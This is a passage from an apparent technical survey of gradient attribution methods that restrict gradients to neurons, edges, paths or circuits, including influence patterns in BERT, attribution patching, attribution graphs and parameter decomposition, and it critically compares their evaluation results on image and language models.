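Optimisation without clipping wins the insertion test by a wide margin. Integrated Gradients has a lower cosine similarity on both networks, but optimisation without clipping has by far the largest squared error. Its deletion scores are the worst in the table, but the gap is too small to reveal the problem. Subtracting deletion from insertion, as some evaluations do, still puts it first on both networks. Someone who looked only at the output would therefore choose optimisation without clipping, even though it finds objects in black images. This is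 the best evidence so far that output tests can give high scores to the wrong internal route in real classifiers, as they do in the small network.

How much clipping helps depends on what it is compared with. VM's squared error on VGG-16 is 6.6 times lower than without clipping, but only about 5% lower than that of Grad-CAM++, which is not designed to preserve activations. IBM has a clearer advantage in insertion, scoring 0.566 against 0.477 for Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, AVM preserves activations best of all, which is consistent with its good behaviour on black images with that network.

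The results also depend on which layers are clipped. With VM on VGG-16, clipping only layers 1 to 16 gave an insertion score of 0.525 and a squared error of 0.559, close to the results for clipping every layer. Clipping only layers 16 to 30 gave 0.430 and 0.717. Changes that begin in the early layers spread toward the output, and clipping near the output does not undo them.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that preserving activations is only a proxy for preserving the computation. Covering most of a photograph inevitably changes many activations, including those of neurons that responded to the background and had little effect on the class. The squared error counts those changes in full. Weighting each neuron by its contribution would better measure whether the computation was preserved, but it would first require a way to decide which neurons were critical.

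## Restricting gradients to paths and circuits in transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far were image classifiers, where choosing the neurons largely determines which routes a gradient can take. Language models are built as transformers, in which almost every part connects directly to every later part. Choosing neurons therefore still leaves many possible routes, so researchers have developed ways to select the connections or the routes themselves.

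### Nodes, edges and paths

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads, and each head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it attends to. The MLP block contains the neurons and works on each position separately. Skip connections add each block's output to the vector that entered it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. A normalisation step rescales the vectors, usually before each block.

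Every block adds to the same total, so a head in the first layer feeds the last layer both directly and through the blocks in between. A signal can enter or skip each block, so a model with 12 layers and 24 blocks has 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes at a single position, before counting the choice of head or neuron.

One can restrict a gradient by node, by edge or by whole path. PruneGrad and the pathway gradient restrict by node, keeping some neurons and every connection between them. Restricting by edge is more selective. In the small network at (4, 1), the gradient is (1.5, −0.5), and x2 gets a negative score because of its connection to g2 through h2. Blocking the edge from h2 to g2 gives (1.5, 1). No choice of neurons can produce this result, because x1's score depends on g2 and x2's on h2, and keeping both neurons also keeps the edge between them.

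Restricting gradients by path is even more selective than restricting them by edge. Suppose the routes a → m → c and b → m → d share neuron m. Keeping the edges of both routes also keeps a → m → d and b → m → c. Excluding these two while keeping the original routes requires specifying whole paths.

Most circuit work on images has used nodes. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Through Circuits* that earlier circuits in vision models consisted of neurons, which show what information the model encodes but not how that information moves through it. They instead build circuits from edges in vision transformers.

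### Influence patterns

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, restrict by path. BERT is an early transformer that predicts hidden words in a sentence. A pattern π is a sequence of nodes from an input word to the output, in which each node can reach the next. The nodes need not be neighbours, so a pattern stands for every route that passes through all of them in order. Its influence is the sum over those routes of the product of the derivatives along each one, averaged over points z on a straight line from a baseline to the input, as in Integrated Gradients. By the chain rule, nobody has to list the routes:

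influence of π = average over z of ∏ᵢ ∂πᵢ/∂πᵢ₋₁ at z

Each factor is an ordinary gradient between two named nodes and includes every route between them. In the small network at (4, 1), the pattern from x2 to y has an influence of −0.5. Adding g1 to the pattern restricts it to the route through g1, which has an influence of 1, and adding g2 instead restricts it to the route through g2, which has an influence of −1.5.

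Finding the strongest pattern is harder than scoring one, because the average comes after the multiplication, which rules out the usual efficient algorithms for finding a best path. Lu and colleagues use a greedy search:

1. Start with the pattern that contains only the input word and the output.
2. In the first layer, try adding the vector at each position in turn, and keep the one that gives the pattern the most influence.
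3. Repeat for each later layer.
4. Between each pair of chosen vectors, choose a single attention head or the skip connection in the same way. One route remains.

If a word's total influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative pattern. For x2 in the small network, it would choose g2. The search can miss the strongest route if other routes through the same node cancel it, making the node's total small. Lu and colleagues compared the greedy patterns with 1,000 random ones for each of 100 words, and on average the greedy pattern beat more than 999 of them. The search is therefore much better than chance, though random patterns are a weak baseline.

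The experiments used six grammar tasks, in which BERT chooses between forms such as "is" and "are", and one task of judging whether a film review is positive. The output being explained was the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. Across all the tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the head and skip nodes in the patterns. In sentences with "farmer" or "farmers" as the subject, for example, the subject's influence stayed at its own position through the skip connections until one head in the last layer moved it to the verb. Methods that follow only attention weights cannot show this. The percentage depends on the search, which compares the skip connection with each head separately. When influence is spread thinly over many heads, the search therefore picks the skip connection, even if the heads matter more in total.

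The patterns also distinguish between words with similar scores. When the subject was singular, the word "that" in "the farmer that …" influenced the verb along the same route as the subject, as if BERT treated it as a singular pronoun. When the subject was plural, the influence of "that" went through a different attention head.

Lu and colleagues report that patterns account for information flow 74% more accurately than an attention-based method and 25% more accurately than layer-based ones. To measure this, they kept only the nodes in the patterns of words that supported the correct answer, replaced all other nodes with zeros, and recorded how often the reduced model still answered correctly. Every baseline kept the same number of nodes. These are the averages over the seven tasks, where guessing would score about 0.5:

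| Nodes kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All of BERT | 0.92 |
| Influence patterns, one vector per layer | 0.98 |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 0.89 |
| Highest average gradient in each layer | 0.59 |
| Strongest attention weights | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.55 |
| Influence patterns, single routes through heads and skips | 0.72 |
| The same, with each skip replaced by all the heads | 0.52 |

The 74% advantage is roughly the increase from 0.57 to 0.98, so it compares a score close to guessing with a nearly perfect one. The 25% combines two very different baselines. The advantage over Dhamdhere and colleagues' conductance score is about 10%. Conductance is the natural comparison because a pattern's influence reduces to it when the pattern has only one internal node, so the 10% measures the gain from choosing nodes that work together.

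The first two rows show a more serious problem, which is that the reduced model is more accurate than BERT. On a task about the gender of reflexive pronouns, it scores 0.99 and BERT scores 0.73. A sub-network that faithfully represented BERT would repeat its mistakes. The selection used the correct answer and kept only the words that supported it, so it probably removed the evidence that had misled BERT. The test therefore shows that the patterns are sufficient for the right answer, but it doesn't show how BERT reached the answer it gave.

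A pattern also covers only part of a word's influence. On the grammar tasks, the single routes accounted for 14% to 21% of the total positive influence, even though they made up fewer than two in every million routes. On film reviews, they accounted for 1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that evidence about sentiment may be more spread out, and that the larger model used for that task has more routes.

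### Attribution patching

Much of the later work looks for circuits, sub-networks that carry out a particular behaviour, by comparing two prompts. In one standard task, indirect object identification (IOI), a model reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" and should answer "Alice". A corrupted prompt changes the names so that the answer changes too. Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt and measures the effect on the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes path patching as confining the change to a chosen path through the network.

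Each patch needs its own forward pass, and a model can have a very large number of edges. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the score of a component as

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a and a′ are its activations on the original and corrupted prompts and L is the output being measured. This is gradient times input for a hidden component, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the idea to edges. For an edge from u to v, one multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input. The circuit then consists of the edges with the largest absolute scores.

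The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two prompts, but it often changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* compared the estimates with real patching and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value, so the initial slope overestimated it.

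The opposite error occurs where the gradient is close to zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) deals with this by averaging the gradient over inputs on the straight line between the two prompts. With m points on the line, the method takes about m times as long. The small network shows both versions if (2, 1) is the original input and (2, 0) the corrupted one:

| Edge | Real patching | Attribution patching | Integrated version |
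|---|---|---|---|
| h2 → g1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| h2 → g2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| either edge from h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attribution patching misses the edge into g2 because g2 is inactive at (2, 1) and passes no gradient. The integrated version finds the edge because it averages gradients along the line, and g2 is active on the part nearest (2, 0).

The integrated version matches real patching exactly here, but the resulting circuit would poorly describe how the network computed its output at (2, 1). It includes an edge into a neuron that was off and omits h1, which contributed 2 of the 3 units of output, because h1 has the same activation for both inputs. Patching measures contributions to the difference between two outputs, so anything the two prompts share cancels, however much it contributes to either output.

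*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, includes a method that replaces the straight-line path with one that adapts to the model, and another that removes edges one at a time as long as performance stays within a tolerance. It offers different types of method so that users can check one circuit against another.

Such circuits are usually averages over many prompts from one task, and may not carry over to another. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found in GPT-2 for IOI with the integrated method scored 0.63 for faithfulness on IOI but 0.24 on a second task. Mixing examples from both tasks produced a circuit of the same size that scored 0.63 on each, so the circuit depends heavily on the examples used to find it.

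### Attribution graphs

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trace gradients between learned features. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

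The substitution is far from exact. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model, the substituted model's most likely next token matched the original model's in about half of the test prompts. To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference back as a constant correction at each layer, so that every output matches the original. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have effects but are not themselves explained.

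They also hold two other things at their values from the original run: the attention weights and the numbers by which normalisation divides. An attention head computes

output = Σₛ αₛ · V xₛ

where xₛ is the vector at position s, V is a fixed matrix and αₛ is the attention weight. The weights normally depend on the vectors, but once they are constants the output is linear in the vectors. Dividing by a constant is linear as well, and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs. The effect of one feature on the pre-activation of a later one is then linear, and the edge between them gets the score

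A = (activation of the source) × (derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to it)

Adding up all the edges into a feature gives its pre-activation exactly. Completeness therefore holds at every feature in the graph.

The pathway gradient freezes neurons, which blocks every route through them, but freezing a head's attention weights blocks only the influence on where the head attends, so the head still passes information along. Fixing the attention weights removes part of the gradient because they vary smoothly with the input. This step has no equivalent in a ReLU network, where fixing which ReLUs are on leaves the gradient unchanged because their slopes are already constant near the input.

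The full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Their default settings typically keep a tenth of the nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by 20%. In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote that word's first letter.

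The corrections guarantee that the outputs match, even if the mechanisms differ. The researchers therefore also tested the graphs by changing features in the original model and observing the effects on other features and on the output. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations.

A similar gradient can be used without learned features. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how Pythia-1b, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They scored each MLP neuron by its activation times its gradient, with every nonlinearity frozen during the backward pass. They then replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with averages to test whether those neurons were necessary. To test sufficiency, they instead used activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical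 number and checked whether the model's preferred verb changed.

In the trained model, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the main channel for agreement. Early in training, the model was already about as accurate, but it used many more neurons and different heads. The same behaviour can therefore come from quite different sub-networks, even in one model at different stages of training.

### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

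Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing attention limits the graph to showing what information moved between positions, not why it moved. For some prompts, the reason it moved is the main thing to explain.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered with "B". The attribution graph had a strong edge from the token "B" in the list of options to the answer "B". This edge is accurate but uninformative, since the graph would look the same for any answer the model copied from the list. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to B and not to A or C.

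Their remedy uses the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before converting the scores to weights. The score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that receives information (the query) and one from the position that may supply it (the key). If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. For the multiple-choice question, the important pairs included a "correct answer" feature at the option 1945. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's answer.

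In a second example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model completes it with "Sally". The relevant heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the two positions. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature on the key side, the model proposed common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that other heads compensate when their attention is not frozen, much as g2 becomes active when h2 is removed.

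The method explains attention scores one at a time, but attention weights depend on the scores at all positions, so a full explanation would also have to cover why the other positions scored lower. A second limitation is that effects passing through MLPs are no longer linear, because Kamath and colleagues switched to features of the residual stream to identify which head carried each edge. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses the same question by looking for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token, using a single forward pass and no replacement model.

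One could also leave attention unfrozen and let the gradient pass through it. The trouble is the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with values 10 and 0, and their scores are 5 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.993, so the output is 9.93. Here are three measures of how much the score of 5 mattered:

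| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Set the score to 0 and recompute | 4.93 |
| Score times gradient | 0.33 |
| Score times gradient, attention frozen | 0 |

The softmax is saturated because the weight is already close to 1. The gradient underestimates the score's effect by a factor of about 15, and freezing removes the effect. Averaging the gradient as the score rises from 0 to 5 would give 4.93. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which uses gradients to trace the computation in a small language model, lists saturated softmax functions as one reason that local gradient-based scores can be unrepresentative of a component's wider effect.

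### Decomposing a model's parameters

That study uses pieces of the weights as the parts of the network. It decomposed the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. Each piece is the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. Unlike a transcoder's features, the pieces add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder that the method tracks separately.

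The researchers train another network alongside the decomposition to decide which pieces an input needs. For every piece at every token, it predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A piece with a value of 1 has to stay, while one with a value of 0 should be removable, entirely or partly, without affecting the output. One penalty pushes these values down so that as few pieces as possible count as important. On average, the trained method marks 205 pieces per token, about 2% of those in use, as needed to some degree.

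Another part of the training objective tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a number m between g and 1 and penalising any change in the output. A piece with g = 0 can therefore take any strength from none to full, independently of the others. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method draws some at random and also uses gradients to search adversarially for the combination that changes the output most.

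This is much stricter than removing everything unimportant at once. Two pieces with opposite effects may be harmless to remove together but harmful to remove separately, in which case both count as important. The small network gives a neat example. At (2, 1), both {h1, h2, g1} and {h1, g1, g2} preserved the output of 3, so ordinary pruning could not choose between them. Suppose we apply the stricter test to neurons and scale the one left out by m:

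| Neuron left out | m = 1 | m = 2/3 | m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h2 | 3 | 2.67 | 3 |

Scaling g2 has no effect because it is already zero. Scaling h2 to two thirds lowers the output, just as reducing x2 to two thirds did, because g2 is still inactive at that point. An adversarial search would find this point and reject the sub-network that relies on a dead neuron. Partial ablation therefore addresses the main weakness of the preservation criterion, at least in this case.

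The effect on a real prompt was large. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for the pieces needed for this prediction in two ways, with and without the random and adversarial tests, and then measured the probability of "her" under different treatments of the remaining pieces:

| Search | Pieces kept | Scaled by importance | Random partial ablation | Adversarial partial ablation |
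|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tests | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six pieces fell into two groups with clear roles. One carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detected the verb "lost" and promoted a pronoun. The six pieces were even enough to predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they gave "her" a much higher probability than the whole model did, and an adversarial choice of strengths for the other pieces made the prediction fail. According to the researchers, the six pieces promote the right answer but don't include the parts of the model that suppress competing answers.

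They expect the same problem wherever people find sub-networks by masking without adversarial tests, which includes much of the work on circuits. Lu and colleagues' reduced BERT, which outperformed the original on some tasks, fits this description. Random partial ablation didn't prevent the problem either. A search that used only random tests kept 14 pieces, which failed the adversarial test just as badly.

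The adversarial test also has a weakness, because the worst combination of strengths may put the network in a state that no text would produce. Failing the test then shows that an unimportant piece could interfere, not that the model used it. The researchers accept that complete robustness is not necessarily desirable, and their decomposition is not completely robust. Its outputs diverged moderately from the original model's after 20 steps of adversarial search (a KL divergence of 0.83), but the divergence reached 25 with 160 steps. So 150 pieces is a more cautious account than six, but the right number depends on how strong an adversary one considers reasonable.

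### Do circuits improve token attributions?

Circuits might help score input features, the original use of gradient attribution. A researcher could find a circuit, freeze everything outside it, and backpropagate through the circuit to the tokens. A direct test would compare the resulting token scores with those from the full network on the same prompts. I have found no such test from 2025 or 2026.

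One reason may be that the field evaluates circuits differently. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes the MIB benchmark as ranking a model's internal components, intervening on those outside the top of the ranking, and measuring how well the model preserves its output. A circuit can do well on this benchmark without anyone using it to compute token scores.

Circuits found by comparing prompts might not help either. On the small network, comparing (2, 1) with (2, 0) selected only the edges from h2. The gradient restricted to those edges is (0, 1), which gives x1 no credit, even though removing x1 lowers the output by 2 and removing x2 does not lower it. A similar problem appears in GPT-2. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, traced contributions to the output for IOI prompts and for similar prompts in which no name repeats. Most of the components that earlier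 patching experiments had assigned to the circuit appeared much less often in the traces for the second set. Components in the first layer had high contributions in both sets, like a constant bias. A circuit based on the difference between the prompts would tend to omit these first-layer components, and therefore some of the routes by which tokens affect the output.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison closes one type of route everywhere. AttnLRP, the transformer version of LRP, sends relevance through the attention weights as well as through the values they average. A variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. Chen and colleagues tested both on GPT-2 with 300 sentences, removing tokens in order of relevance and in the reverse order and measuring the area between the two curves. Higher is better:

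| Method | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' own method | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP, attention frozen | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

Blocking gradients through the attention weights reduced the score by about a quarter. The highest-scoring method also holds the attention weights at their original values, but it divides credit equally among the queries, keys and values, so tokens still get credit for attracting attention. These results come from one small model and concern a whole class of paths rather than a circuit chosen for the prompt, but they suggest that restricting gradients can remove important evidence.

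Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, report a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method sends the direction that represents the target token backward through a linearised copy of the model, with activations held at their original values. They removed the highest-ranked tokens in one test and kept only those tokens in another, and subtracted the first score from the second. Higher is better:

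| Method | Factual statements | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Best method based on attention weights | 19.57 | 72.40 | 11.89 |

A linearised backward pass can therefore beat ordinary gradients by a wide margin, but this one still runs through every head and neuron. Jantsch and colleagues also varied the balance between routes that carry content (the values, and a similar part of the MLPs) and routes that control where it goes (queries, keys and gates). Token scores on the factual statements were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content. Like the comparison of AttnLRP with CP-LRP, this suggests that it helps to keep the routes through queries and keys, which freezing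 the attention pattern blocks.

Two other methods come close to using circuits for this purpose. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) finds the tokens that contributed to a learned feature through particular attention heads and hides the rest of the text. This is meant to give a language model cleaner examples for describing the feature, so the paper evaluates the descriptions and not the token scores.

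*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers* (Sula, 2026) adjusts the score of each image patch using the gradients of learned features. This improved one measure of faithfulness by 9.7% to 43.0%, depending on the dataset, compared with TransMM, an established method that combines attention with gradients. The derivation in *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* shows that the adjustment adds up the contributions of all the features in a layer and leaves out only the part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct. The improvement therefore does not come from selecting a circuit.

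## Whether restricted gradients are more faithful

Researchers have compared restricted gradients directly with full-network methods for image classifiers, but not for language models. Most of these comparisons come from the people who proposed the restricted method. They found that it did much better than plain gradients and about as well as Grad-CAM, but some of the improvement may come from the smoothness of the maps and have little to do with the choice of neurons.

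### The pathway gradient's results

Khakzar and colleagues (2021) tested the pathway gradient with neurons chosen by NeuronMCT and by NeuronIntGrad. They ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet and on Birdsnap, which contains photographs of 500 bird species, with ResNet-50. They trained the network three times for each combination of method and share of removed pixels. They also ran LeRF on both datasets and on ImageNet, and measured the change in the output as a fraction of its original value. The table gives the areas under the curves, and lower is better in every column.

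| Method | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap | LeRF, CIFAR-10 | LeRF, Birdsnap | LeRF, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.702 | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.085 | 0.044 |
| Gradient times input | 0.723 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.043 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
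| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 0.580 | 0.117 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | 0.574 | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

NeuronIntGrad improves greatly on the plain gradient, reducing the ROAR area by 21% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on Birdsnap, and the LeRF area by 78% on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients had the worst ROAR score on CIFAR-10 when applied to pixels, but the same formula applied to neurons selected a pathway with one of the best scores.

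The unsmoothed NeuronIntGrad version scores better than Grad-CAM in three columns and worse in two. The larger of the two ROAR differences is 0.010. Khakzar and colleagues used three training runs per setting and reported no spread, so differences of this size cannot support a ranking. They describe the two methods as performing equally. The pathway gradient does produce a much more detailed map.

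The plain gradient is also a weak baseline. It did no better than a random ranking of pixels in the ROAR test in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, and Khakzar and colleagues' tables don't include a random ranking for comparison. A good method has to beat the plain gradient, but doing so is only weak evidence that the method is good.

Removing the whole image would change the output a great deal, so the small LeRF areas almost certainly mean that the curves stop long before that point. The test therefore mostly measures how well a method identifies the background, which may be why a coarse method like Grad-CAM is so hard to beat.

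The pathway gradient also passed the weight randomisation test. Khakzar and colleagues randomised the weights of ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first and compared the maps for 1,000 ImageNet images using rank correlation and a measure of visual similarity. The maps changed clearly, unlike those from guided backpropagation. But the plain gradient also passes, and a gradient through randomly selected neurons probably would too.

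### PruneGrad and RectGrad in the same tests

Khakzar and colleagues ran similar tests on PruneGrad in 2019 and reported the results as charts. PruneGrad did best at LeRF on CIFAR-10, Birdsnap and ImageNet. In ROAR it was among the top methods, with Grad-CAM and PruneGrad-Mid, the coarse version that stops at an intermediate layer, but only PruneGrad-Mid beat Grad-CAM. They suggest that interpolation explains the difference, because a smooth map covers the parts of the object that a grainy one leaves visible.

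The weight randomisation test reversed the order of the two versions. PruneGrad's maps changed about as much as those of the plain gradient, which was the most sensitive method. The maps of PruneGrad-Mid and Grad-CAM stayed more similar to the originals, which Khakzar and colleagues again attribute to interpolation. Both versions of PruneGrad use the same pruning procedure, but interpolation seems to have improved PruneGrad-Mid's score on one test and lowered it on the other.

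RectGrad did badly in these experiments. It scored about the same as guided backpropagation in ROAR, and objects were still easy to recognise after the half of the pixels it ranked highest had been removed. It also failed the randomisation test, as it did in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. It slightly outperformed gradient times input in the ROAR test in the original RectGrad paper, but that test did not include Grad-CAM, the full-network method that has been hardest for restricted gradients to beat.

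The charts also show that ROAR scores improved as PruneGrad increased the share of neurons removed from zero, then worsened at 95%. This matches the visual impression that maps lose parts of the object above about 80%. It also makes it less likely that ROAR simply gives better scores to sparser sub-networks, because the sparsest one did not score best.

The version of PruneGrad that replaces the gradient with a 20-step search gives evidence about which neurons matter. On the unpruned network, the search picked out pixels that barely mattered in ROAR, but it picked out more important pixels after Khakzar and colleagues removed just the dead neurons.

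Removing dead neurons doesn't change the first gradient step, but it can change later ones, because the removed neurons can no longer become active as the image changes. So at least some of the improvement in this experiment came from keeping the search within features already present in the image, without any choice among the live neurons.

### How much of the gain is smoothness

The pathway gradient has its clearest lead in the last row of the table, but that is the only row with a smoothed map. Khakzar and colleagues applied a morphological opening, which replaces each score with the lowest one nearby and then each result with the highest one nearby. This removes isolated bright pixels but keeps solid patches. On CIFAR-10, the smoothing lowered the ROAR area by 0.050, five times the margin between the unsmoothed version and Grad-CAM. On Birdsnap, it turned a deficit of 0.003 into a lead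 of 0.006.

They did not smooth the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients, so the table cannot show how much smoothing would have improved these methods. Song and colleagues found that blurring almost any map improves its ROAR score, and their data suggest that the effect can be very large. They measured how much neighbouring values differed in each method's removal masks, which is low for smooth maps. Across three datasets and three levels of removal, this measure accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

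Their random masks give an idea of the scale. On CUB-200, another dataset of bird species, they retrained ResNet-50 after removing either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle:

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.756 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.677 | 0.620 | 0.698 |
| Random rectangle | 0.659 | 0.438 | 0.282 | 0.171 | 0.053 | 0.320 |

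The rectangle contains no information about the network or the bird, yet it more than halves the average accuracy. The pathway gradient's ROAR area on Birdsnap was a little over a third of the plain gradient's. The datasets and training differ, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable, but a change in the shape of the removed region could plausibly produce much of the gain Khakzar and colleagues measured. They did not report how smooth their unsmoothed maps were, which one would need to know to settle the question.

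ROAR's bias towards smooth maps may also have affected the tie between Grad-CAM and the unsmoothed pathway gradient, because Grad-CAM's maps are very smooth and the pathway gradient's are much finer. If smoothness helped Grad-CAM more than it helped the pathway gradient, the tie understates how well the pathway gradient ranks pixels. This argument applies only to the comparison with Grad-CAM. The plain gradient's maps are speckled, so the bias probably favours the pathway gradient over it.

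LeRF may have a similar bias. With a speckled map, it removes scattered pixels from all over the image, including the object, while with a smooth map it removes large pieces of background. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly as random patches were removed, whereas a vision transformer tolerated the loss of large parts of the image. Khakzar and colleagues used ResNet-50 for two of their three LeRF tests, so scattered removals could have lowered the plain gradient's score a lot, however well it ranked the pixels.

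### Smoothing the full-network gradient

The obvious control is to smooth the full-network maps too. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, come closest to running it. Their method, FORGrad, breaks the gradient into spatial waves and discards those above a cut-off frequency. It does not select any neurons. They chose the cut-off for each network and attribution method by maximising the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,280 ImageNet images, then measured the result on 1,280 others. On ResNet-50, where higher is better:

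| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| SquareGrad, which averages squared gradients | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | not filtered |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.33 | not filtered |
| RISE | 0.41 | not filtered |

Filtering closed about three quarters of the gap between the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, and it raised SmoothGrad well above Grad-CAM. These results do not show how filtered gradients would score in ROAR or LeRF, and Khakzar and colleagues did not report insertion or deletion scores. Still, a restricted gradient that matches Grad-CAM may be no better than a full-network gradient with a simple filter.

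SquareGrad gives another reason for caution, since it outperformed Grad-CAM without any filter. Neither of Khakzar and colleagues' papers compared its method with SmoothGrad or SquareGrad, so Grad-CAM was the only one of the strongest full-network methods in their tests.

To test whether smoothing merely raises the metric's score without making attributions more faithful, Muzellec and colleagues used the filtered gradient to predict how small changes to an image would alter the output. Its predictions were nearly as accurate as those of the unfiltered gradient and clearly better than those of shuffled gradients. They also traced many of the high frequencies to max-pooling and found the same pattern in an untrained ResNet-50, which suggests that part of the speckle reflects the architecture more than what the network learned.

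However, filtering did not help on every measure. μFidelity removes random sets of pixels and correlates the resulting loss of confidence with the attributions of those pixels. The score stayed at about 0.40 for the plain gradient and fell slightly for several other methods. Muzellec and colleagues argue that this measure favours speckled maps, since random maps with more fine detail scored higher. If so, standard tests differ in whether they favour smooth maps, and whether a restricted gradient looks like an improvement can depend on the test.

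Smoothing attribution maps can change ROAR scores by as much as the gap between leading methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced another method, InputIBA, which estimates how much predictive information each pixel supplies. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than InputIBA in ROAR on CIFAR-10, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps.

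### The missing controls

The simplest control is a sub-network of the same size, drawn at random from the live neurons. Khakzar and colleagues did not run this control in either paper, and no later work appears to have. Lu and colleagues kept random nodes in BERT as a baseline, but they measured whether the reduced model answered correctly, not whether its gradient gave good token scores.

We can partly predict what the control would show. Suppose each neuron stays in the sub-network with probability p, independently of the others. In a plain layered network with L hidden layers, every route from input to output passes through L neurons, so it survives with probability p^L. The gradient is a sum over routes, which gives

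average restricted gradient = p^L × full gradient

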